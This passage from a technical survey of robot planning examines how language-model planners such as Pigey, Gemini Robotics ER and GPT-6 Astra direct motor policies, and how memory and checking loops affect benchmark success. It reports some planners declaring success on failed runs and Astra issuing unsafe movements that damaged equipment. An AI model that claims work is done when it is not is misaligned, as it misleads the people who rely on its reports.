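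But the person helped the planner a good deal, by explaining why the block wouldn't move and by telling it to return to the earlier task. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the planner would have returned to that task on its own after the interruption. It does show that the earlier goal was still available, because the text describing it was still in the prompt. These are single examples with no success rates, so they show that such behaviour was possible in 2022, but not how dependable it was.

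### Writing a program instead

SayCan and Inner Monologue both need a skill for every step. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead had the language model write a short Python program for each request. The program can do arithmetic and call functions that detect objects or move the gripper. To move a can "a bit to the right", SayCan would need a skill with roughly that description, while a program can read the gripper's position, add ten centimetres and move there.

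The researchers compared this with a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language, using a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls. On multi-step tasks like the examples in the prompt, programs succeeded 97% of the time and the language planner 86%. On new kinds of task, programs succeeded 80% of the time and the language planner 64%. Programs also succeeded on 62% of new tasks that needed exact geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, which the language planner couldn't attempt.

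A program can contain its own feedback loop. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a robot is told to move right until it sees an apple, and the generated code checks the camera on every pass through a loop. This is a simple form of what Rao and Georgeff call blind commitment, because nothing in the loop ends it if there is no apple. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes every instruction is feasible and that they cannot tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

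The approach has had many successors. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes later systems that combine written programs with monitoring and repeated interaction. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), the main bottleneck is still connecting discrete code to a continuous and unpredictable physical world.

### What persisted

SayCan carried the task from one step to the next only through the prompt, which contained the request followed by a growing list of steps. Inner Monologue added reports about the world and the planner's own notes on what remained to be done. Code as Policies could keep a "session" by appending each new command and program to the prompt, which let a user say "undo the last action". It could also save functions for later programs to use, but these functions were skills and didn't give the robot a reason to use them.

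Replacing FLAN with PaLM amounted to an early version of the model-replacement test. The skills and requests stayed the same, and the robot pursued the same goals more successfully. We would expect this if the goal was in the planner's context and the weights provided the ability to pursue it. If the text stating the goal had been erased halfway through a chore, SayCan would still have had a working arm and all its affordances, but no request against which to score its skills. Finishing a chore had much the same effect, because the program discarded that text and began the next request from the same 17 examples.

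## How do current robots divide work between planner and motor policy?

SayCan's language model chose from a fixed list of skills and received no images of the kitchen. Planners in the robots of 2025 and 2026 usually receive camera images, and they send a VLA short commands in ordinary words instead of choosing from a list. Designers still disagree about how much the planner should do and what it should pass to the policy.

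### Three layers

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, from November 2026, describes a robot's software as three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| System 2, the deciding layer | Interprets the request, chooses the next step, checks the result | No fixed rate: from about a second to tens of seconds per decision |
| System 1, callable skills | Carries out a step | 5 to 200 updates a second for skills that control movement |
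| System 0, the body controller | Keeps the joints on target and the robot upright | 50 to 1,000 updates a second |

System 2 is the planner and its harness. System 1 is everything the planner can call, including the motor policy, object detectors and motion planners. The names echo the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

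Robots split the work mainly because some movements have to happen quickly. When an object starts to slip, a person's grip begins to tighten after about 74 milliseconds. A planner that takes ten seconds over each decision has to leave such corrections to something faster. The scene may also change during those ten seconds, which limits what the planner can usefully pass down. "Place the cup on the shelf" is still a good instruction if the cup has moved three centimetres, but a list of joint angles may not be. This is a practical reason to pass down instructions in words, even if no person reads them.

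The layers are roles, and one network can fill two of them. Some systems skip the middle layer, as when GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, sends movement targets directly to the body controller.

### Fetching a red cup

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* traces the outer loop through the request "Find the red cup and bring it to the dining table." Each pass has six steps:

1. **Interpret the request.** The planner reads it alongside whatever the harness supplies, such as a note about where cups belong. If the request is ambiguous, the planner can ask.
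2. **Decide.** It plans four subtasks (locate, grasp, carry and place the cup) and selects the first.
3. **Invoke.** It calls a skill and specifies the details, such as which object and which units of measurement.
4. **Execute.** The skill runs, while the body controller keeps the robot stable.
5. **Verify.** The planner checks what happened.
6. **Continue, replan, ask or report.** The planner moves to the next subtask, tries something else, asks the user or announces that the job is done.

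After the first pass, the harness holds the cup's identity, its location and the time of the observation, and the next pass starts with that information.

Verification involves four separate checks: whether the skill accepted the command, whether the movement has ended, whether there is evidence of the intended physical effect, and whether that effect is what the user wanted. If the gripper closes on empty air, the first two checks pass but the third fails. If the robot delivers the right cup to the kitchen table but the user wanted it somewhere else, only the fourth fails.

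In the paper's example of a failure, the grasping skill reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The planner attributes the miss to the cup's handle, which had hidden the grasp point, so it has the robot view the cup from another side and try a different grasp.

The second question can also mislead. If a skill doesn't respond in time, the robot may still have completed the action, so a harness that repeats "add a scoop of coffee" could add two scoops. The harness should check the scene before retrying. The red cup is a worked example, not an experiment, and existing systems fall short of it. According to the paper, success detectors are biased towards reporting success.

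### Passing down a sentence

A VLA trained on commands like "pick up the cup" can do little with a request for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second model above the VLA. This upper model receives the camera images and the full request, and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The lower model, the VLA π0, moves the arms to carry out that command. The two-factor formula for π0.5 in the first section also describes this split, except that Hi Robot has a separate network for each factor. Both networks started as copies of the same vision-language model, with about three billion parameters.

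Training the upper model required examples of complicated requests, which robot recordings rarely contain. The team therefore cut its recordings into clips of single skills, each lasting one to three seconds, and used a larger model to generate a request that could have led to each clip. For a clip labelled "pick up KitKat", it might generate "Can you get me something sweet?"

Hi Robot's upper model runs again to choose a command after one second, or as soon as the user speaks, whether or not the robot has finished the previous command. It does not separately check whether the last step succeeded. If the robot fails to grasp a piece of lettuce, for example, the next image shows the lettuce still in its box, and the model will probably issue the same command again.

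The user can interrupt, for example by saying "leave it alone", and then has to signal when the robot may return to the earlier task. As in the Inner Monologue demonstration, a person helps the robot keep its goal through the interruption. Shi and colleagues report that the system matched people's intentions better and completed more of its tasks than either a VLA alone or a version with an off-the-shelf model as planner.

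π0.5 does both jobs with one network, which Black and colleagues trained on subtask labels such as "rearrange the pillow" as well as on movements. Although no second model is involved, the user's request can affect the arm only through the subtask that the network writes, much as in Hi Robot.

### A planner that calls the policy as a tool

Google DeepMind's robots pair a VLA with an "embodied reasoning" (ER) model, a vision-language model with extra training in spatial judgement, planning and tracking progress. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which the ER model calls the VLA as one of its tools, much as a chatbot calls web search.

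When asked to "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", the ER model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA can divide this into steps such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and then into movements such as "move the gripper to the left". Each level includes less of the purpose than the one above. The jacket is being packed because of the forecast, but the last instruction refers to neither the weather nor the jacket.

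This VLA can also write out its intermediate steps before moving, which the developers call "thinking". In one run, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. Its next written step was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. The VLA made this change without an instruction from the planner, so it does some of the planning even in this design.

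The developers tested the division of labour on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. The score was the share of progress made, which is more forgiving than a count of finished tasks. The VLA alone, with thinking switched on, scored at most 44%, while the full system often came close to 80%. They also replaced the ER model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and sorted the failures by cause:

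| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from planning. Both systems used the same VLA, but it also failed less often under the better planner, perhaps because the instructions were easier to follow. The figures have no error bars, so the smaller differences could be chance. Failures can be divided between planner and VLA because the instructions are sentences, which lets a person reviewing a failed run tell whether the instruction was wrong or the arm failed to carry it out.

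### Gemini Robotics ER 2 and 2.5

The next generation, released on 30 July 2026, paired a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, with a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. The VLA could control a whole humanoid, while earlier versions had controlled only the upper body. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers declare VLAs, navigation software or other functions as tools and stream video, audio and text into the planner. The planner can work out the next step while the robot is carrying out the current one. In one demonstration, it directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

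The team compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, using a real VLA, a simulated VLA and a person steering the robot remotely. ER 2 did better in all three settings. The test with a human operator comes closest to testing the planner alone, since a skilled operator makes fewer clumsy movements than a VLA. It also shows that this kind of planner needs to know little about the person or policy moving the robot, as long as they can act on an instruction given as a sentence.

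Two results measure how well ER 2 tracks progress. It assigned video frames to the correct one of five levels of completion 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When it had to find the moment of a key event, its accuracy was 91.3% and its average error was 0.96 seconds. An error of a second hardly matters for deciding that a rubbish bag is tied, but it matters a good deal for deciding when to stop pouring coffee, the example Hansen and Xu give.

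ER 2 can also coordinate several robots, such as the Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed Franka Duo. According to Google DeepMind's undated product page *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the robots can recognize one another's physical strengths and delegate tasks. A robot in such a team could work on a subtask that another robot assigned, without receiving the user's request.

Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that ER 2's tasks last "several minutes" and involve hundreds of decisions. π0.5 cleaned kitchens for longer, 10 to 15 minutes, with no separate planner and no memory. Duration is therefore a poor measure of how well a robot keeps track of a goal, because a long task can be easy if the camera always shows what remains to be done.

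Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a new VLA of the same name on 10 November. The model does not change how work is divided between planner and motor policy. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models across more than 200 tasks, with movements 20% to 30% faster.

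In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. An ER model tracked the workflow, Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that the company had not disclosed the number of trials or the length of the task. The 96% is also hard to interpret without knowing what counted as one success. If it refers to single brackets, and errors are independent, the robots would get a set of ten right only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), which is much worse than if it refers to complete sets.

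### Passing down a hidden vector

In Helix, from the humanoid robot company Figure, the upper network sends the lower network a latent representation instead of a sentence. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, this is a list of numbers that only the lower network has learned to use. The lower network produces movements 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 has a similar design. The list can carry details that a short command leaves out, such as the exact angle of a handle, and it probably takes less time to produce than a sentence.

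The drawback is that nobody can look up what the robot is trying to do next, although a person can still read the instruction given to the upper network. Suppose the instruction is to clear the table and the robot reaches for a cup. The upper network may have chosen the cup as the next subgoal. Or it may have passed on only general information about the scene, and the lower network reached for the cup out of habit, because the people in its training data usually started with cups. The networks that put a bowl on a plate after an empty instruction showed the same kind of habit. An observer can't tell which explanation is right by watching the robot.

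Researchers could help separate them by saving the vector from a run in which the robot was about to pick up a plate, then feeding it to the lower network while a cup and a plate are both in reach. If the arm goes for the plate, the vector encoded something like a choice of object.

When the subtask is readable, researchers can run the same experiment by editing text. They can change "pick up the cup" to "pick up the plate" and see whether the arm follows the new subtask. Separately, they can change the user's request and see whether the subtasks change with it. If both changes have the expected effect, the overall goal is in the planner's context, and the policy receives only the next piece of it.

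A readable plan doesn't prove that the robot is following it, since a policy can ignore its instructions, as π0.5 did with the abstract requests that Galanti and colleagues gave it. The text is better evidence when the motor policy receives the request only through that text, as in Hi Robot and π0.5. The "thinking" VLA in Gemini Robotics 1.5 has both its instruction and its own notes in context when it moves, so the notes could describe one plan while the instruction drives another. Only editing the notes would show whether the arm follows them.

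### Which part is doing the deciding?

Companies use labels such as "System 2" and "brain" loosely, so *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a test. A component or group of components acts as the deciding layer if and only if it makes two kinds of decision. It must decide how to proceed, either by choosing the next subgoal and a skill to achieve it or by choosing to continue, retry, replan, ask or stop. It must also judge from evidence whether the last step or the whole task achieved its goal. Both kinds of decision must be identifiable from outside, either in the component's output or by replacing the component in a controlled experiment.

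| Component | Chooses the next step | Judges the outcome | Acts as the deciding layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan's planner | Yes | No | In part |
| A success detector | No | No, it only supplies a score | No |
| π0.5's subtask stage | Yes | Not visibly | In part |
| Upper network of Helix or GR00T N1 | Hidden | Hidden | Not unless a replacement experiment shows it |
| Hi Robot's upper model | Yes | Only through its next command | Unclear |
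| Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 and ER 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts on success detectors, π0.5, Helix and GR00T N1 come from the paper, and the others follow from applying its test. The success detector is the least intuitive case because it only scores an image, although it seems to judge outcomes. Another part decides whether the score is high enough and what to do about it. Hi Robot is difficult to classify because its upper model would produce the same words whether it detects a failed grasp and repeats the command or writes the command that best fits the picture without detecting any failure.

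When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced ER 1.5 and the VLA stayed the same, planning failures nearly tripled. This is good evidence that ER 1.5 was making the planning decisions.

The test does not depend on speed or the type of software, so a hand-written decision tree could pass. It also does not require a goal to last. A planner can meet every condition while it fetches the cup and keep nothing once the cup is on the table.

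## How much does an outer loop add to a fixed motor policy?

When a robot improves, the cause may be its motor policy, its planner or the checks between them. Researchers can isolate the outer loop's effect by freezing the policy and running it twice, once with the user's whole request and once with short commands from a planner. In "Physical Agency", Galanti and colleagues call the rise in success with the planner the "orchestration gap". They measured it in July 2026 with Pigey, the system from the first section that makes a table safe for a visiting child.

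### Pigey, call by call

Pigey's planner is a general-purpose vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the tests on a real robot. It never moves the arm directly. It works through five main tools:

- **Perceive** returns an image from the wrist camera, the state of the arm and a list of the objects that a detector has found.
- **Pick** grasps one object from that list.
- **DropAbove** releases the held object over a chosen place.
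- **VLARollout** has π0.5 carry out a short command.
- **Done** ends the task.

Pick and DropAbove call a conventional grasp planner instead of π0.5. The planner, built on a system named TiPToP, works out a grip and a collision-free path from the geometry of the scene. It suits rigid objects on a table. π0.5 handles cloth, cables and objects inside containers.

A typical run goes like this:

1. The planner reads the request and a running record of the subgoals it has tried, how each turned out, what the gripper holds and which objects are already in place.
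2. It makes one tool call.
3. After a Pick, the harness reads a sensor that measures the gap between the fingers. If they have closed on nothing, the step counts as a failure, even if the grasp planner reported success. The planner also checks the wrist image for the right object.
4. The planner places the object only once it has verified the grasp.
5. If the grasp failed, the planner looks again and retries once at the object's present position. After a second failure it passes the job to π0.5. If π0.5 makes no progress, the planner can return to the grasp planner.
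6. The run ends when the planner calls Done or has used up its budget of tool calls. Running out counts as a failure.

Most of these rules appear only in the planner's prompt, so the planner could fail to follow them. The harness enforces a few in code. It rejects any Done that does not come straight after a Perceive, so the planner has to get a new image before it stops, though it could still misinterpret that image. The planner must also choose names from the detector's list, because a detector given the word "doll" will often attach it to whatever object stands out.

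### Thirty tasks on a real arm

Galanti and colleagues ran 30 tabletop tasks five times with each of three systems. One was π0.5, given the full request. Another was TiPToP by itself, which plans a whole pick-and-place from one look and carries it out "open loop", without checking anything on the way.

| Type of task | Tasks | π0.5 alone | Open-loop planner | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick-and-place | 4 | 95% | 80% | 100% |
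| World knowledge ("something you would put in ratatouille") | 4 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Conditions ("the smallest object") | 4 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Several steps | 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Spatial relations | 4 | 20% | 75% | 100% |
| Obstacles and safety | 4 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recovery from interference | 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Memory of an earlier scene | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 30 | 16.7% | 48.7% | 97.3% |

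Only part of the jump from 16.7% to 97.3% is due to the loop. The open-loop planner includes a vision-language model that works out which object a request refers to, and this was enough to solve nearly all the tasks that required world knowledge or depended on a condition. Checking alone would not have fixed π0.5's trouble with abstract requests.

The outer loop matters more when a task has several steps or someone interferes. In one test, the robot had to put a doll on an empty plate, or in an empty bowl if no plate was free. While the arm was moving, a person dropped something onto the plate. Pigey's planner detected the change and redirected the doll to the bowl, which an open-loop plan could not do because it has no step for checking the scene again.

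Simple pick-and-place comes closest to testing the checks alone, since Pigey and the open-loop planner use the same grasping software. The open-loop planner failed in four of 20 trials and Pigey in none. If checking made no difference, all four failures would still fall on one side about one time in ten, so the result is only suggestive. Pigey could also fall back on π0.5, which did well on these tasks unaided. Testing a version of Pigey that could move only through π0.5 would separate the effect of the loop from that of having a second way to grasp.

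Pigey failed in four of 150 trials. Two were failed grasps. In the other two, the planner declared success when the robot had not achieved the goal, which can only happen in a system that checks for success.

The result was similar over more trials on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, positions and goals of familiar tasks. π0.5 alone succeeded 12.8% of the time and Pigey 53.3%. The gain ranged from 6 points on one group of tasks to 79 on another. Here too, Pigey had hand-written controllers for grasping and placing that π0.5 alone did not.

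### Twenty steps in a row

Pigey's running record is meant for jobs of ten to twenty steps. The eight-step calculation for SayCan assumed that the robot notices either every failure or none, and a real check falls somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that one step works, d the chance that the robot detects a failure, and n the number of steps. With one retry after each detected failure, a step ends well with probability

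q = p + (1 − p) · d · p

and the whole job succeeds with probability qⁿ. For twenty steps at p = 0.95:

| Checking | One step ends well | All twenty do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| One retry, every failure detected | 99.75% | 95% |
| One retry, 80% of failures detected | 98.8% | 79% |

To match the middle row without retries, the motor policy would have to fail once in 400 steps instead of once in 20. That would be hard to achieve with more training data, which is why a simple check can help so much. Missed failures limit the benefit. With 80% detection, as in the last row, five of every six remaining failures went unnoticed by the robot, so a better detector would help more than a second retry.

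Like the SayCan figures, these assume that one step's failure doesn't make the next more likely and that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. If retries work only half the time, the 79% drops to 54%. It therefore makes sense for Pigey to switch from the grasp planner to π0.5, since the two methods tend to fail on different objects. The formula also leaves out damage, such as a bottle knocked over on step three that changes the conditions for steps four to twenty.

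### A planner that moves the arm itself

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and several groups tested whether it needed a separate motor policy. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model images from three cameras and a tool for setting each gripper's target position. Software with no learned parts computed the joint movements, and then the model received new images. They ran it 2,100 times on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

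Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard of 10 September. The best of those policies, DM0.5, succeeded 19.3% of the time. On open-ended tasks, such as picking out an object from a description, Astra succeeded 31% of the time and DM0.5 about 2%. On long-horizon tasks, however, Astra succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for GalaxeaVLA, the policy ranked just below DM0.5. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. But that description wasn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.5 had the same text and tools and succeeded 0.9% of the time.

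Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials on real hardware after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) report 40% success across a set of real tasks. Simple pick-and-place was reliable, but some tasks that required exact alignment failed every time.

By November it was clear that part of the weakness on long tasks came from the harness. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept Astra fixed and changed what surrounded it, much as Galanti and colleagues had done with π0.5. The original harness had discarded all but the last two sets of camera images. Keeping every image, and interrupting each movement after 0.8 seconds so that the model could receive new ones, raised the RoboDojo score from 29.7 to 38.0. This score gives partial credit, so it runs higher than the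 success rate. Adding finger-sensor readings and estimated depth raised the score to 42.4. Finally, letting the model run code to calculate positions from the images and removing a limit of 100 decisions per run raised it to 50.3.

On long-horizon tasks the score rose from 21.5 to 52.2, but the exact gain is uncertain because the first figure comes from the full 2,100 runs and the second from a set of 111. More than half of the gain came with the final step, which changed two things at once. An earlier test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the limit on decisions per run accounted for much of Astra's apparent inability to finish long tasks. When they let the model issue up to four moves per decision, long-horizon scores also rose, mostly because a few runs no longer ran out of decisions.

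The same split between understanding and execution appears in other models. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in one harness. The models scored 86% to 99% on following instructions but only 39% to 47% on general manipulation. In a very small test, Astra succeeded at putting a block in a box in all four layouts when it had a record of earlier decisions, but in only two when the record was removed. In both failures, the robot picked up the block and then kept attempting the same placement, as expected of a policy without memory.

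### Putting the policy back

If Astra chooses well but handles contact badly, and a trained policy does the reverse, combining them is the obvious design. Two studies compared Astra alone, a trained policy alone, and the two combined in simulation. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot had Astra review each movement that π0.5 proposed and either accept it or replace it with its own. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), Yao, Zou and colleagues let Astra switch between moving the robot itself and handing control to a policy for up to 300 control steps. They tried this with π0.5 and with InternW0-Δ, a policy that models how the scene will change as well as how to move.

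| Benchmark | Runs | Motor policy | Policy alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | 50 | π0.5 | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa365 | 75 | π0.5 | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 50 | π0.5 | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| EBench | 510 | π0.5 | 41.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| EBench | 510 | InternW0-Δ | 49.2% | 46.7% | 56.0% |

In every row the policy did better with Astra than without it. The RoboCasa365 comparison is particularly useful because every arrangement used the same starting states and the same frozen copy of π0.5. The 15.7% for RoboDojo comes from published results that the Galbot team reweighted. On RoboDojo, π0.5 still supplied 85.6% of the movement, so Astra's corrections to about one step in seven had a large effect.

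The gains are uneven, however. On RoboCasa365's single-skill tasks, which π0.5 had trained on, it had 13 successes in 25 both with and without Astra. On new combinations of skills, π0.5 had one success in 25 alone and nine with Astra, but Astra alone had 14, so the policy was more of a hindrance there. π0.5 set a mug under a coffee machine three times out of five on its own, but never with Astra in charge.

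On EBench's 15 long-horizon tasks, adding Astra as an outer loop raised π0.5 from 33.4% to 40.2%, but the stronger policy, InternW0-Δ, went from 42.0% to 40.4%. InternW0-Δ's lack of improvement fits the arithmetic worst, because checking and recovery should help most in long tasks.

Yao and colleagues trace this to poor coordination. Astra could control when the policy ran and for how long, but not what instruction it received. In EBench the policy got the full task instruction every time, even when Astra was delegating only the step of lowering a gear into place. Pigey, by contrast, sends π0.5 a subgoal. Astra also delegated with little regard for what the policy could do, leaving it 60% of the movement on seven tasks where π0.5 alone almost never succeeded. When control returned to Astra, its next command often moved one arm without instructing the other to keep its grip. In nearly a fifth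 of those cases, a dropped object or similar problem followed within two calls.

Stopping too early also remained a problem. When Astra controlled the robot directly, it ended 21 of its failed runs by claiming success. In seven of these, it had loaded a dishwasher but left it open. When Astra could call a policy, the number of false claims fell to 15 or 13, mainly because the policy finished the job before Astra claimed success.

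An outer loop helps a fixed motor policy when the planner can give it usable commands, check their effects and avoid interfering with what already works. If the planner lacks any of these abilities, it can cause the policy to fail at tasks the policy would have completed alone.

### While the robot waits

Most of these simulated results depend on the world staying still while the model computes. The Galbot team tested walking by having Astra specify a humanoid's posture and joint movements half a second ahead. Thirty seconds of motion took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused its physics during every call. The robot stayed upright but ended 6.5 metres short of its goal. A specialised planner needed about 0.08 seconds per decision and reached the goal in 13 seconds.

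EBench also kept the scene still while Astra decided, and Yao and colleagues did not measure how long that took. The simulator in *JustRUA* waited while the model's code ran. The four-model comparison used ten simple tasks, most of which involved just picking up the right object. Astra averaged 32.5 minutes and 16.7 decisions on them, or nearly two minutes per decision, including movement.

On the real robot, Pigey could not pause the scene during planner calls. Its trials took two to six minutes and three to 15 calls, so very roughly half a minute per call, including the arm's movement. That delay is acceptable when the task involves a doll on a table, but not when milk is heating on a stove or a child has picked up scissors. The success rates above mostly come from tasks where nothing changed while the planner was deciding.

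### One instruction at a time

During a trial, Pigey behaves much like an agent with a persistent goal. When asked to put a doll in a basket with no doll in view, the planner has the robot lift a box, finds the doll underneath and continues the task. It changes the robot's actions as needed but keeps the same goal until it assesses that goal as achieved.

None of Pigey's five tools lets it report that a task is impossible, so if someone had taken the glue to work, it could go on looking until its calls ran out. Rao and Georgeff call this blind commitment, though here the number of calls is limited. The harness that Zhang and colleagues used has a "give up" tool for runs that the model judges beyond saving, which is closer to single-minded commitment. Both studies keep the instruction fixed for the whole run, so neither tests whether the robot would stop if the child's visit were cancelled.

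Galanti and colleagues also tried seven different models as Pigey's planner on LIBERO-PRO, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. Success rates stayed between 44.3% and 53.3%. The robot still pursued the same requests whichever model was used, so the goal was in the text they all received rather than in one model's weights.

That text lasts only as long as the trial. Astra kept nothing from one EBench episode to the next, and the same was true in *JustRUA*. Scoring also stops at Done, so a robot earns no credit for noticing an hour later that somebody has put the glue back on the table. These experiments measure how well a robot pursues one instruction that a person has just given it, and they provide good evidence that the loop helps with that. They could not have shown whether any of the goal outlasts the instruction, because nobody left the robot running afterward.

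## What does a robot remember while it carries out one task?

A robot often needs information that its cameras no longer show. If its arm blocks the view of a cup it is reaching for, the robot needs the last few seconds of video to place its fingers. A robot that packs three bananas into a box behind it can't see the box when it turns back for the next banana, so it needs to keep count. Once salt has dissolved in a pot of water, the robot can't tell by looking at the pot whether it has already added the salt.

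For the cup, the robot needs detailed images that are useless a minute later. It can record the count and the salt in a few words, but it may need that record for 15 minutes.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RMBench*, define how much memory a task requires. It is the smallest number of past observations with which a robot could still act optimally:

memory needed = min { k ≥ 0 : some policy π(a | o_t, k past observations, ℓ) is optimal }

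The policy may choose which k observations to keep, but it gets no label for the current stage of the task. Suppose a robot must move a block off its pad, press a button and put the block back. It needs one past observation, an image of the block on its original pad. If the robot must instead find the right order of some blocks by trial and error, it needs several, because it has to know which orders have failed.

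### MEM: recent video and a written summary

MEM, the memory that Torne and colleagues added to π0.6, stores the recent past as video and the more distant past as text. It divides the work between two policies:

π_high(ℓ̂, m_{t+1} | o_t, m_t, ℓ)

π_low(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−K:t}, ℓ̂, ℓ)

This is the same split as in π0.5's formula, but here the high-level policy also reads the current summary m_t and writes a new one. The low-level policy also receives the instruction and the last K observations.

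In general training, those observations were six frames spaced a second apart. Training for particular tasks extended this to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds. An image network divides each frame into patches, and every fourth layer combines each patch with the patch at the same position in earlier frames. The network passes on only the current frame's patches, which carry information from the earlier ones, so the rest of the VLA processes no more image data than it would without memory.

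The robot's own network writes the summary, a skill it learned from examples written by another model. Torne and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf language model the subtasks from each recording, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to write a summary that kept only the information still needed for the rest of the job. For example, if the robot had put a green, a blue and a yellow bowl in a cabinet, the summary needed to include only the number of bowls and where the robot had put them.

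The summary also leaves out failed attempts. Torne and colleagues tried the simpler method of listing every past subtask, and it worked much worse. People giving demonstrations rarely fail, so "pick up bowl" usually appears once in a training list. A robot that keeps missing the bowl produces a list that repeats this entry, unlike the lists it was trained on. But because the summary omits failures, a missed grasp may be recorded only in the video, which the robot keeps for less than a minute.

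The main tests lasted up to 15 minutes. In one, the robot fetched the ingredients and cookware for a recipe. It had trained on 42 recipes and was tested on five of them in unfamiliar kitchens. In the other, it cleaned a kitchen, which involved about eight subtasks. Each policy had ten runs per recipe or task, so only large differences are meaningful, but removing either the video or the summary clearly hurt performance. Without the summary, the robot could lose track of recipe steps or fail to close doors it had opened.

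Shorter tests compared the video with kinds of memory that take less computation. Averaging all past frames into one token (a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit) worked for counting scoops of coffee but often failed when the robot had to remember where several mugs had been. A history of joint positions helped only when the robot had to remember its own movements, and not, for example, which drawer a person had used.

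### Text that includes the next step

Xu and colleagues use only text as memory. Their upper model describes finished steps in the past tense, then adds the next one, such as "I am going to pick up the red radio". It keeps details such as the radio's colour and location until that step is over, then compresses them. Unlike MEM's summary, this text can include a failed grasp, and that record may lead the model to reopen the gripper and try again.

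In a simulated package-sorting task, the memory raised average success across the stages from 41.7% to 63.9%. When the robot had to place four packages in turn, π0.5 alone never got beyond the second, but with memory it placed all four in 12.5% of runs. The test on a real robot was much easier, since the robot only had to pick up a block and put it on a plate. Over 20 trials, success at each stage (picking up, moving and placing) rose from 50% to 55%, a difference of one trial.

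### Memory that stays with the planner

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMem*, give the planner all of the memory and the motor policy none. The planner has three records:

- **Keyframes** are images that it selects from the latest eight frames. There is no limit on how many it keeps, but the largest set in the experiments was 24.
- **Subgoal history** lists the commands it has issued. A script adds each new command to the list.
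- **Facts** are short notes, such as which trays were occupied at the start. The planner rewrites the whole list each time, so it deletes a fact by leaving it out.

The subgoal history doesn't show whether a command succeeded, so the planner has to work that out from new images. SayCan's prompt also leaves this information out, while Pigey's running record includes it.

The motor policy receives the overall task, the current command, the present camera images and the robot's joint positions. A command can include a point in the image, such as the spot to grasp. Hu and colleagues varied both the memory and the commands on six simulated tasks, with 900 runs for each combination:

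| What the planner has besides the latest frames | Success with points | Success with words alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three records | 67.0% | 22.9% |
| Subgoals and facts | 56.9% | not tested |
| Keyframes | 28.1% | not tested |
| Nothing | 23.8% | 17.8% |

Memory added 43 percentage points when the planner could point, but only five when it couldn't. Suppose the planner remembers which of three identical containers hides the red cube. The instruction "Pick up the container that hides the red cube" does little to help a motor policy that has no record of the cube. More precise wording, such as "container 2 of 3, counting from left to right", raised the average only to 24.6%, perhaps because the motor policy couldn't match such descriptions to the image. Giving the policy instructions as sentences makes a robot's plan easy to inspect, but can leave the policy unable to use much of what the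 planner remembers.

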